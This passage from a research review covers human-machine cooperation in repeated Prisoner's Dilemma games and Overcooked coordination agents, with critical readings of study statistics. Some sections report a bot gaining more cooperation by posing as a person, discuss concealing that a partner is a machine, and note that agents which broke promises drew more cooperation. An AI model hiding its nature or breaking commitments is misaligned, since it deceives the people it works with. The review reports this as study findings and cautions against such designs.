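Pairs of S# agents cooperated far more consistently than human or mixed pairs. Even without messages, S# pairs did as well as two people who could talk. Crandall and colleagues trace the difference to two habits, loyalty and honesty.

Loyalty here means continuing to cooperate after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. S# usually did so, but many people stopped cooperating, and almost all of them earned less as a result. Honesty means keeping verbal commitments. S# typically carries out its proposals because it bases its messages on what it is about to do, while a sizeable share of the participants broke some of their commitments.

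The researchers estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if everyone had been as loyal and honest as S#. They assumed that all other behaviour would have stayed the same, which is a strong assumption because in a repeated game a change in one player's moves also changes the other's. Two copies of S# also have the same experts and interpret every message identically, an advantage that two strangers do not have.

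S++ chooses among its experts by a hand-written rule. In *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, Pedersen and Crandall (2026) trained a DQN to choose instead, using S++ as one of its training partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They compared the usual exploration, in which the agent occasionally chooses at random, with a two-phase method. In the first phase, the agent chooses experts entirely at random and learns from the results. In the second, it plays another set of games without random choices and learns from those.

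They scored each agent separately with partners inclined to cooperate and partners who were not, and took the lower score as its adaptability, where 1 is about as good as possible. Averaged over three games, adaptability was 0.188 with the usual exploration and 0.418 with the two-phase method. In one of these games, three hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable hare alone. Of 90 networks trained in this game with the usual exploration, 41 hunted the hare and 49 hunted the stag regardless of what the other hunters did.

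That split makes luck in training a more plausible explanation of the DQN result in Schelble and colleagues' experiment, but it does not show how such agents affect people. The seven people who played the hunting game played only with each other and with simple scripted hunters, not with the trained networks.

### Telling people that they are playing with a machine

The participants who cooperated with S# did not know it was a machine. A year later, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether knowing would matter. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, some with S++, which sent no messages, and some with another person. Within each group, they told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and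 told the others the opposite.

People cooperated in 46% of their decisions with S++ and 41% with other people, averaged over what they had been told about their partner. Telling people that S++ was a bot lowered their cooperation with it by about 10 percentage points. The paper plots the four conditions as curves but doesn't print their averages. If the label "bot" also lowered cooperation with a human partner by 10 points, the overall figures imply roughly the following rates.

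| Actual partner | Participants told | Number of people | Implied cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | "a person" | 160 | 51% |
| S++ | "a bot" | 188 | 41% |
| Person | "a person" | 170 | 46% |
| Person | "a bot" | 180 | 36% |

Posing as a person, the bot therefore got more cooperation than a real person did. When participants knew what it was, it got less.

S++'s advantage was that cooperation with it stayed about level over the 50 rounds, while cooperation between people declined. By the end, pairs with an openly declared bot had caught up with human pairs, but only because the human pairs had become less cooperative.

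The label made no significant difference to people's first move, but in the second and third rounds they cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether their partner had just cooperated or defected. The gap lasted through all 50 rounds, even though the partner rewarded cooperation. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

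The bot probably helped the gap persist. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, and a lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. People's small initial reluctance could therefore have led the bot to cooperate less, giving them less reason to change their minds. Only the first few rounds come close to measuring prejudice alone, because later rounds also reflect this feedback.

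Concealing that a partner is a machine would avoid the loss of cooperation, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that asking people for permission to conceal it would reveal it. People could only agree to such deception beforehand, as a general policy.

### How far the disclosure penalty holds

Later experiments have found penalties of different sizes, and sometimes none. These experiments used different kinds of agents as well as different labels, so it is hard to say why some found no penalty.

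The agent most similar to S++ is the optimiser in Blonski and colleagues' experiment, where participants also knew what they were playing against. People cooperated less with machines than with other people, and the gap widened over the ten games, clearly for the optimiser and less certainly for the imitator (p = 0.06). At the two lower continuation probabilities, the optimiser defected, so people had good reason to cooperate less with it, but they had no such reason with the imitator.

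Whether people are told that a player is a machine seems to matter less when they cannot single it out. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed groups of three people and one scripted bot, which did not learn. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole. Depending on the condition, the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average, and participants believed it was either a person or an AI.

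Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, regardless of the bot's label. The estimated difference between labels was about one token and far from statistically significant. People gave more when others had given more in the previous round, and Mutzner and colleagues conclude that behaviour matters more than identity.

The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. The bot's behaviour had no clear effect either, even though its contributions ranged from nothing to everything. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Anyone who gave less to take advantage of the machine would also have hurt two people.

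Mutzner and colleagues say their data rule out a label effect larger than about 4 tokens. That is probably too confident, because their model treats the 236 participants as independent even though they played in groups of three. If the correlation within groups was 0.3, the sample carries about as much information as 148 independent people.

Talk may also reduce the penalty, as the S# study suggests it would. In Anwar and Georgalos' experiment, participants knew that their partner was an AI. It was GPT-5.2, a language model with no special training for the game. One free-form conversation before each game raised participants' cooperation from 49% of rounds to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. The extra conversations added little, perhaps because the model's cooperative openings left little to negotiate.

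With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the model than other participants did with a human partner. The difference was borderline, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero. So there was no sign of a machine penalty once people could talk, but it is less clear whether talk removed one, because no human pairs played without chat. The researchers also ran the no-chat and human-pair sessions at a different university from the other two conditions. They consider the two student populations comparable, and the location is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 35 points, though it might explain a difference of 8.

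When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had usually defected first: in 99.6% of cases without chat, 81.5% with one conversation and 95% with a conversation every round. This resembles the lack of loyalty that Crandall and colleagues saw in people. Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept 94 to 98% of their promises to cooperate conditionally. This is weak evidence of people's honesty because the figure combines their promises with the model's, and people made only about 23 of the 441 such promises in the conversations before play.

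Being nice is apparently not enough to earn people's cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), students in China played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time, and each player sent two messages before every decision. The machine partners were GPT-4 agents that differed only in their written instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair, where "fair" meant giving weight to equal outcomes while slightly favouring their own. Half of the 1,152 participants knew for certain whether their partners were people or machines.

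Participants who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated clearly less with selfish agents, and also with cooperative agents (by about half a standard deviation), even though the cooperative agents always kept their word. Participants took advantage of the cooperative agents despite rating them as more trustworthy than people.

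People treated even the fair agents slightly differently from other people, making agreements with them more often but also breaking those agreements more often. These two differences may have cancelled out in the overall rate. With 144 people in each condition, the study could also easily have missed a small remaining penalty, such as 0.2 standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. The researchers describe this as a correlation, and promise-breaking went together with the agents' other traits, so it would be rash to build agents that break promises deliberately.

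The results for the cooperative agents match those of *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a study from Jaume I University in Spain that compared human partners with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. In single-round games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human, but in repeated games they cooperated less with the agent. The experiment also recorded what participants expected their partner to do. Those who expected cooperation were more likely to defect if the partner was artificial, which fear of a hostile machine cannot explain.

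The agent was probably trained to imitate people rather than to maximize reward. *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2021), an earlier working paper from the same laboratory, describes an AI partner trained on data from human-only sessions.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Deroy (2021) had already reported nine experiments in which people were less inclined to cooperate with AI agents than with humans, and attributed this to a readiness to exploit the machines rather than a lack of trust in them. That readiness is also consistent with the low earnings of Blonski and colleagues' optimiser in the games it opened by cooperating.

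This tendency is not universal. In a 2025 study of two economic games, Deroy and co-authors found that participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. Participants in Japan also felt much the same about exploiting a cooperative partner whether it was a machine or a human, unlike those in the United States. The 10-point penalty measured among online workers, and its absence among Chinese students, may therefore depend as much on the participants as on the agent.

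## Overcooked: how an agent's training partners affect the team's score

In the two-player cooking game Overcooked, both players get the same reward for each dish the team serves, so people cannot gain by exploiting a cooperative machine the way some did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers use the game mainly to find out which training partners prepare an agent to work with strangers. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on that problem.

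### The game and its kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the commercial video game Overcooked for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions into a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter to earn the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The researchers scored games of 400 steps in five kitchens, and later studies have kept those kitchens as the standard set.

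| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tight space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to serve |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks must travel round a ring without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter beats carrying them round it |

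### From self-play to a human proxy

Let S(π, p) be the average total reward of a team in which the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy p. Self-play looks for the policy that does best with a copy of itself:

maximise S(π, π)

This works well in competitive games, even against people, because an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that expects perfect play. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes can lower the team's score. Carroll and colleagues show the difference with a small example. In the competitive version, the agent chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner responds correctly, but both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

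Two good players can also fail to coordinate without either making a mistake, because they may have learned different conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by pairing agents from separate runs of the same self-play algorithm. In the Forced Coordination layout, the agents earned 200 points with copies of themselves and 10 with agents from other runs.

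Carroll and colleagues replaced the copy with a human proxy, h, so that the agent learned to

maximise S(π, h)

They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two sets. They used one set to build the proxy for training and the other to build a separate proxy for testing. The proxies were crude, and some got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. The researchers therefore added a rule that made a stuck proxy move at random. They also found that training worked best when the agent began with self-play and was gradually paired with the proxy more often.

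With real people, the agent trained with a proxy outscored the self-play agent in most kitchens, and in some of them significantly, even though the proxy was much worse at predicting these people's moves than at predicting the test proxy's. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent adapting to the person. They base this on watching the games, but the explanation is reasonable, since an agent that has practised with an imperfect cook has had to learn what to do when its partner fails to bring an onion.

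### Partners at several levels of skill

Strouse and colleagues showed two years later that an agent could do better with people without any human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them on average:

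maximise the average of S(π, p) over partners p in the pool

Partners trained from different starting points learn different conventions, and their saved versions differ in skill. This variety in skill had a large effect on scores. With a human proxy, FCP teams delivered 10.6 soups per game when trained with the full pool, but 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding different network designs to the full pool did not improve scores.

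In the human experiment, 114 people recruited online played with agents from every training method, in random order and in different kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred, and how strongly. FCP agents scored higher than self-play agents, agents from a population that had trained together, and agents that had trained with a human proxy. People also preferred the FCP agents.

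The comparison with the proxy method is weaker evidence against training on human data than it seems. Strouse and colleagues collected only five games between people per kitchen, and they used half of that data to build the proxy for testing. Training with varied simulated partners worked better than training on a small set of human games, but a larger set might have done better.

Because the partners in the pool were frozen, the agent had to do all the adapting. The higher scores with people therefore most likely came from the agent coping better with its partners. This may include doing more of the work alone, which training with helpless partners would encourage. The next section examines that possibility.

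A pool like this also lacks partners with different preferences, because all of its members learned from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where every partner in the pool makes onion soup because tomato soup takes many extra moves. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it. The person may have to give up on tomato soup to keep the team scoring, and a decent joint score would then reflect the person's adaptation to the agent.

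### Generating partners instead of collecting them

Training a separate network for every partner is expensive, and any finite pool has gaps. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill the gaps with a method called GAMMA. One network compresses a record of someone's play into a short list of numbers, z. Another takes z and the current situation and produces the actions of a player with that style. A value of z between those of two known partners gives a partner with an intermediate style, so the agent can

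maximise the average of S(π, p_z) over sampled values of z

The records can come from simulated partners or from people, and the researchers can also sample mostly from the region of z that human players occupy. In real-time games with new participants, GAMMA improved on earlier methods that used simulated partners and on those that used human data. But an intermediate style is still a mixture of styles in the data, so if nobody in the records makes tomato soup, the model is unlikely to produce a partner who does.

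Another approach, CoMeDi, trains each new partner to follow a convention that works badly with those of earlier partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* compared it with human teamwork, which few of these studies do. In Coordination Ring, people averaged a score of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and they scored higher only with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045). The paper also checked which of the agent's learned conventions best fitted the situations that arose with people. Where the choice of convention mattered, the one from ordinary self-play was suitable only half the time. People apparently did not all play the same way, so it helped that the agent had learned several conventions.

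### Changing the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to self-play but changed the kitchen, m, from game to game:

maximise the average of S(π, π; m) over kitchens m

A program generates the kitchens by moving the onions, pots and serving counters around. A rule like "always go clockwise" that works in one kitchen is useless in the next, so the agent has to respond to where things are and what its partner is doing. The agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen. Jha and colleagues conclude that self-play is more useful for cooperation than most researchers had thought.

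The method still has limits. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a simpler game, in which two agents earn a reward by going to the same one of two locations and staying there. The agents coped well with new locations, but their scores fell when they met new partners. When both the locations and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP).

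CECP varies partners and kitchens together. The researchers first train a pool of partners across many kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent then learns to

maximise the average of S(π, p; m) over partners p and kitchens m, minus λL

The last term makes the agent predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. L is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the agent gave to the state that actually followed, and λ sets how much prediction counts. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1. The next state depends on the partner's move, so the agent can't predict it well without learning something about its partner. Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, without good results. Removing the prediction term from CECP clearly lowered its scores with other agents.

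In the human experiment, 73 people each played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. The methods included CECP, FCP, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' varied-kitchen method. Each participant was randomly assigned to one kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the CECP agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. Participants also rated the CECP agent as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way than the others. The result is impressive because four of the five rival methods had trained in these kitchens and CECP had not trained in them.

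Zhang and colleagues offer unusually direct evidence that the agent adapts. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal state whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted differently with different partners. For example, in Coordination Ring, the agent may be holding an onion when the nearest pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. With a skilled partner, it usually drops its onion in the nearest pot and leaves the partner to add the last one, but with an unskilled partner it tends to walk to the fuller pot and complete that soup itself.

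The evidence from games with people is weaker. The classifier's estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported, and the agent predicted their movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, but this could be because skilled people are easier to predict. To find out whether the agents changed how people played, researchers would need to compare how the same person acts in the same situation with different agents, or give everyone a final game with an identical partner. People played only one short game with each agent, which left little time for such changes.

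CECP's success also does not seem to come from an especially varied pool of partners. Zhang and colleagues calculated how differently the partners in each pool would act in the same situation, where 0 means identically. The average was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP and 0.43 for CoMeDi, so the most successful agent came from the least varied of these pools. The calculation covered only the five standard kitchens and may miss differences that appear elsewhere. Still, it is evidence against the idea that more variety among partners always produces a better teammate.

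### Working out the partner's strategy during play

An agent can also try to identify its partner's strategy explicitly. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, TALENTS. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper from the same group, reports the same 119-participant experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

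Like GAMMA, TALENTS starts from a generative model of play. The researchers group similar styles into clusters and train the agent to respond to each cluster differently. During a game, the agent keeps a weight for every cluster and updates the weights after each of its partner's actions:

1. It multiplies each cluster's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is −log of the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's action and η is a learning rate.
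2. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It keeps a share 1 − α of each weight and divides the remaining α equally among all the clusters.

Suppose two clusters have equal weights, η is 1 and α is 0.1. The partner fetches a plate, which had a probability of 0.8 under the first cluster and 0.2 under the second. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 after the first two steps, and 0.77 and 0.23 after the third. The third step keeps both weights from falling below 0.05, so the agent can quickly notice if the partner changes strategy after several minutes. When the researchers replaced a simulated partner with a different one halfway through a game, a version of the agent without the third step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

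Participants played a harder form of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen, one round each with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent that had simply trained with the whole pool. Li and colleagues found that the choice of agent affected the team's score (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003), and TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives. The choice of agent also affected people's ratings of how fluent the teamwork was (F(2,122) = 4.31, p = 0.02) and how much they trusted the agent (F(2,122) = 3.23, p = 0.04). TALENTS was rated significantly higher than the pool-trained agent on both, but the papers report no significant lead over GAMMA.

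The second number in each bracket also indicates how many people the analysis used. With three agents and three groups of participants, it should equal 2 × (N − 3), where N is the number of people. That gives 86 people for the score and 64 for the ratings. The researchers say they removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks, which is normal practice. But the trust result leaves out nearly half of the participants, and it was only just significant.

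TALENTS is designed to adapt its behaviour, and the test with replaced partners confirms that it can. People may also have adapted over four minutes, especially with an agent they found easier to follow, but neither the scores nor the ratings can show whether they did.

### Blocking states and steering teams

Kang and colleagues create different partners with a penalty. They choose a state, such as a particular arrangement of the cooks, and change the partner's reward to

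usual reward − α × (1 if the team enters the blocked state, otherwise 0)

In practice, the method uses a smoother version in which the penalty grows as the team gets closer to the blocked state. Partners with different blocked states learn different detours. The method gradually avoids blocking essential states, such as picking up a plate, because partners trained that way would be useless. The final agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. It receives the usual reward and isn't told which states are blocked.

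The table gives average points with a copy of the same agent and with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Method | Coordination Ring, copy | Coordination Ring, other runs | Counter Circuit, copy | Counter Circuit, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 287 | 41 | 158 | 32 |
| FCP | 159 | 166 | 103 | 107 |
| GAMMA | 143 | 142 | 66 | 74 |
| Varied kitchens | 203 | 175 | 82 | 52 |
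| State blocking | 333 | 316 | 246 | 168 |

Part of this lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues adjusted their own method's settings for each environment but followed the official implementations of the other methods.

Forty people then played 60-second games without being told which method they were playing with. State blocking had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the best ratings for fluency and the fewest collisions per delivery. Collisions are a useful measure of what happens during play, but dividing them by deliveries makes the result hard to interpret, because a team that collides just as often but delivers twice as much soup will halve its figure. Even a real drop in collisions would not show whether the agent or the person had stepped aside.

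Most of these methods prepare an agent for whatever its partner does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, want the agent to improve how the whole team plays. They train a pool of five teams, giving a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully, and score each team's quality from 0 to 1. A separate network estimates how closely the current game resembles each team's play. The agent earns an extra reward when the game comes to resemble the play of better teams.

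For example, suppose the play so far looks 80% like a team of quality 0.2 and 20% like one of quality 0.9. The play's estimated quality is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. If the split is 50/50 ten steps later, the estimate rises to 0.55. The agent receives half of the increase, about 0.1, on top of the game's own reward.

In the human study, ten people played alone with each agent, and another 20 played in ten pairs, with an agent as the third cook. Everyone played in three kitchens with three agents: the steering agent, GAMMA, and MEP, a method similar to FCP that rewards variety within the pool. In Pipeline, a two-player kitchen where items must pass through a long chain of steps, teams with the steering agent averaged 251 points, compared with 217 for MEP (p = 0.039) and 174 for GAMMA (p = 0.004). A complete soup earned 34 points in this version, so the lead over MEP was about one soup per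 game. In Forced Coordination with three players, teams with the steering agent averaged 479 points, compared with 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both comparisons).

Those were the only significant differences among 12 comparisons, and the researchers corrected for multiple testing only within each kitchen. With ten people or pairs per condition, the study could easily have missed moderate effects in the other comparisons. The game also waited for every player's move, which removed time pressure. In the three-player games, people trusted the machine teammates less than they trusted each other.

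Of these agents, the steering agent should be the most likely to change what people do. But it can raise the estimated quality by changing only its own moves, because the estimate depends on the moves of the whole team. Sheng and Paleja are releasing records of the 90 three-player games, so other researchers could check whether the same people moved differently with the steering agent.

### Why rankings with simulated partners may not hold with people

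Researchers usually use tests with simulated partners to choose which agents to test with people. Strouse and colleagues chose the agents for their human study this way, and Sheng and Paleja tested people with only the three learned agents that had done best in simulation. This saves money, but an agent that does badly with simulated partners is never tested with people, even though it might do well with them. Studies in which the same method does best with both simulated partners and people, such as those by Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues, therefore provide little evidence about whether simulation ranks the other methods correctly.

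The usual simulated test, cross-play, pairs agents from separate training runs. When all the runs use the same method, as in the table above, a method can score well just because its runs tend to arrive at the same convention, which people may not share. The partners also differ between rows of the table, so the scores are not directly comparable.

In Sheng and Paleja's results, GAMMA outscored MEP with partners played by a language model, averaging 159 points to 134, but MEP outscored GAMMA with people in both of the kitchens with significant results. The samples are too small to establish that MEP is better with people, and the first comparison averages over more kitchens. Still, the simulated ranking would have been a poor guide to how the two agents ranked with people in those two kitchens.

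Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) say in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that researchers have rarely tested directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. They study Lunar Lander, a game in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. In a pilot with 20 people, human players pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, while ordinary learned agents pressed them 6.12 times. An agent that relies on such quick corrections from its partner will not get them from a person. Agents with built-in reaction delays and limited perception came closer to the human rate, at 1.62 presses per second.

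The choice of simulated partners also affected which agent looked best. When each agent played with unseen partners of the kind it had trained with, an FCP agent averaged 280 points and an agent trained with delayed partners averaged 203. With the other kinds of partner, the FCP agent averaged 233 and the other agent 267. This reversal arose mostly because every agent scored lowest with the delayed partners. With kinds of partner that were new to both, the two agents scored about the same.

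Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with all four of their agent types, using ten separately trained agents of each type, and to compare the results with cross-play. The study had not taken place as of October 2026. It will be useful, but limited as a test of rankings, because three of the four types scored nearly the same in simulation (244, 251 and 252 points) and their order may be largely chance. The clearest prediction is that the fourth type, which scored 228, will also come last with people, but a random ordering would also put it last one time in four.

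## Overcooked: who does the work, and at what speed

A good team score can come from an agent that does most of the cooking itself, or from a person who works around an agent that blocks the way. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record which player did what.

### Kitchens that require cooperation

A team's score is good evidence of cooperation only if one player could not have earned it alone. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines cooperation as required when a team can reach a goal but no single member can. For example, a parcel that must fly to another city and then travel by road needs both a plane and a truck. When one member could do the whole job, adding others can only improve efficiency, such as by finishing sooner.

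Two of the standard Overcooked kitchens differ in whether both cooks have to work. In Forced Coordination, only one cook can reach the onions and dishes and only the other can reach the pots and the serving counter, so every soup requires both of them. In Counter Circuit, each cook can reach everything, so one could make all the soup while the other stands still.

### Constructive interdependence

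In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues measure cooperation separately from the score. They count how often what they call constructive interdependence occurs, where one player's action allows the other to take an action that contributes to the goal.

They first translate the record of a game into a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before a player can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true. An action by one player (the giver) at step t and an action by the other (the receiver) k steps later are interdependent if

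effects of the giver's action at t ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action at t + k

where ⊆ means that all the facts on the left are among those on the right. Two further conditions make the pair constructive, as the example of an onion in Counter Circuit shows:

1. At step 40, the person puts an onion on the counter. The effect is "onion on counter".
2. At step 46, the agent picks the onion up, which has "onion on counter" as a precondition. The two actions are therefore interdependent, with the person as giver.
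3. The agent puts the onion in a pot, and the team later serves the soup. The onion has reached the goal.
4. The person never gets the onion back in the same state, and the agent had not held it before. The handover is therefore not a loop.

This counts as one constructive interdependence. If time runs out before the team serves the soup, the pair fails at the third step. If the agent puts the onion down again and the person takes it back, the pair fails at the fourth. If the agent never touches the onion, there is no pair, but the person's move still counts as an offer the agent did not take up.

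The rule against loops stops two players from raising the count by passing one onion back and forth, but it can also exclude useful help. Biswas and colleagues discuss a rescue game in which a nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free up space, takes it back and then treats a victim with it. They would count such cases by marking the kit as "passed temporarily", so the count depends partly on how the researcher describes the objects.

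### What happened to people's offers

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Nearly two thirds had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 rounds of a minute or less in the two kitchens, with a different agent in each round. The agents were trained with FCP, MEP, HSP or COLE. HSP trains an agent with partners that have different preferences, and COLE concentrates on partners with whom the agent coordinates badly.

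The table gives averages per round. "Handovers" are constructive interdependencies in either direction, and "taken up" is the share of people's offers that the agent acted on.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Handovers | Taken up | Forced Coordination: points | Handovers | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 30% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 62% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 18% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 60% |
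| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 19% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 59% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 2% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 63% |

In Counter Circuit, the agents left at least 70% of people's offers on the counter. Even in Forced Coordination, where nobody can make soup without handovers, they left about 40%. Some of those items were probably surplus, such as a fourth onion for a full pot, and beginners may put things down just to free their hands, so not every offer left on the counter was a failure to cooperate. The gap between the two kitchens is therefore more informative than the Counter Circuit figure alone. The study included no human pairs, so there is no baseline for how many offers people leave when they play with each other.

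The FCP figures suggest that people did more of the adapting. The agent took up under 2% of people's offers, so a person would have had to make about 60 offers in a round for the agent to complete one handover. Yet these teams averaged nearly one handover per round, so in almost all handovers the person must have picked up what the agent had put down.

Across rounds, the number of handovers correlated strongly with the score in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation only when a task requires it.

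The first half of that conclusion follows mostly from arithmetic. A soup takes three onions and a dish, and in Forced Coordination all four have to cross the counter. At 20 points per soup, the COLE teams' 56.9 points come to 2.84 soups. That many soups would need 11.4 handovers, and the table lists 11.37. The other three rows fit almost as well. The kitchen layout thus fixes the number of handovers per soup, however well the two players understand each other, so it is surprising that the correlation isn't closer to 1.

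In Counter Circuit, handovers correlated only weakly with scores and accounted for about 4% of the variation in them. The COLE teams made only about one handover for every two soups.

An agent that makes few handovers may also be unable to do the task alone. In another test, the agents played in Counter Circuit with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for them. The FCP and HSP agents took none of these onions and delivered no soup in 50 runs, although one cook can do everything in that kitchen.

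Participants felt less ignored than the take-up rates would suggest. In Counter Circuit, they were asked to rate, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and the average was 3.33, slightly above neutral (p = 0.003). They rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination. The test against neutral treated 169 ratings as independent even though each participant gave several, so the evidence that the Counter Circuit ratings were above neutral is weaker than the p-value suggests.

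### When working apart is the better plan

An unused offer is a loss only if using it would have helped. The results give little sign that teams that passed more onions in Counter Circuit did better, even though passing ought to be quicker. When Biswas and colleagues paired the same agents with human proxies in that kitchen, COLE teams made the most handovers, 7.5, but their score of 100 was the joint lowest. MEP teams made about one handover and scored 140, and HSP teams had the best score, 160, with 4.5 handovers. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways.

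A preliminary training experiment raises the same doubt. Biswas and colleagues retrained agents with FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million steps, using the reward

task reward + α × constructive interdependence

with α at 0.3. The agents' handovers rose steadily during training, while those of agents with the ordinary reward hardly changed. Scores were about the same under both rewards. The researchers take this as good news, because cooperation increased at no cost. But if the extra handovers had made the teams more efficient, the scores should have gone up. It is possible that the agents simply learned to pass things that either player could have fetched just as fast. No one has yet tested these agents with people, who might value a partner that accepts their onions even if the team earns no more.

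People like doing things together, so their offers to cooperate don't prove that cooperating was the better plan either. In *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly*, Curioni, Voinov and colleagues (2022) had participants clear boxes from a touchscreen for points. In half of the trials, one person chose whether to work alone or with a partner. Working together halved the work but halved the points too, and both players had to tap each box at the same moment. Given this choice, people worked together 76%, 75% and 86% of the time in three experiments. In the third, each tap took almost twice as long together as alone (0.99 seconds versus 0.52).

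When participants worked alone, they chose to tap with both hands at once rather than one in only 28% and 35% of trials, so enjoyment of coordinating movements does not by itself explain their preference for working with a partner. All the partners were people, and the preference may be weaker with a machine. Even so, a person who leaves an onion on the counter for a partner may want company as much as efficiency, while an agent that maximises points would be right to ignore the onion if using it would slow the team down.

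The measure also doesn't count cooperation that involves no handover. Two cooks who each run their own pot and step aside when the other carries a soup past coordinate well, but their count may be zero. Biswas and colleagues deliberately limit the measure to cases in which one player builds on what the other has done. It is therefore best read alongside the score, as a description of how a team worked rather than a grade for its teamwork.

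### Changing only the agent's speed

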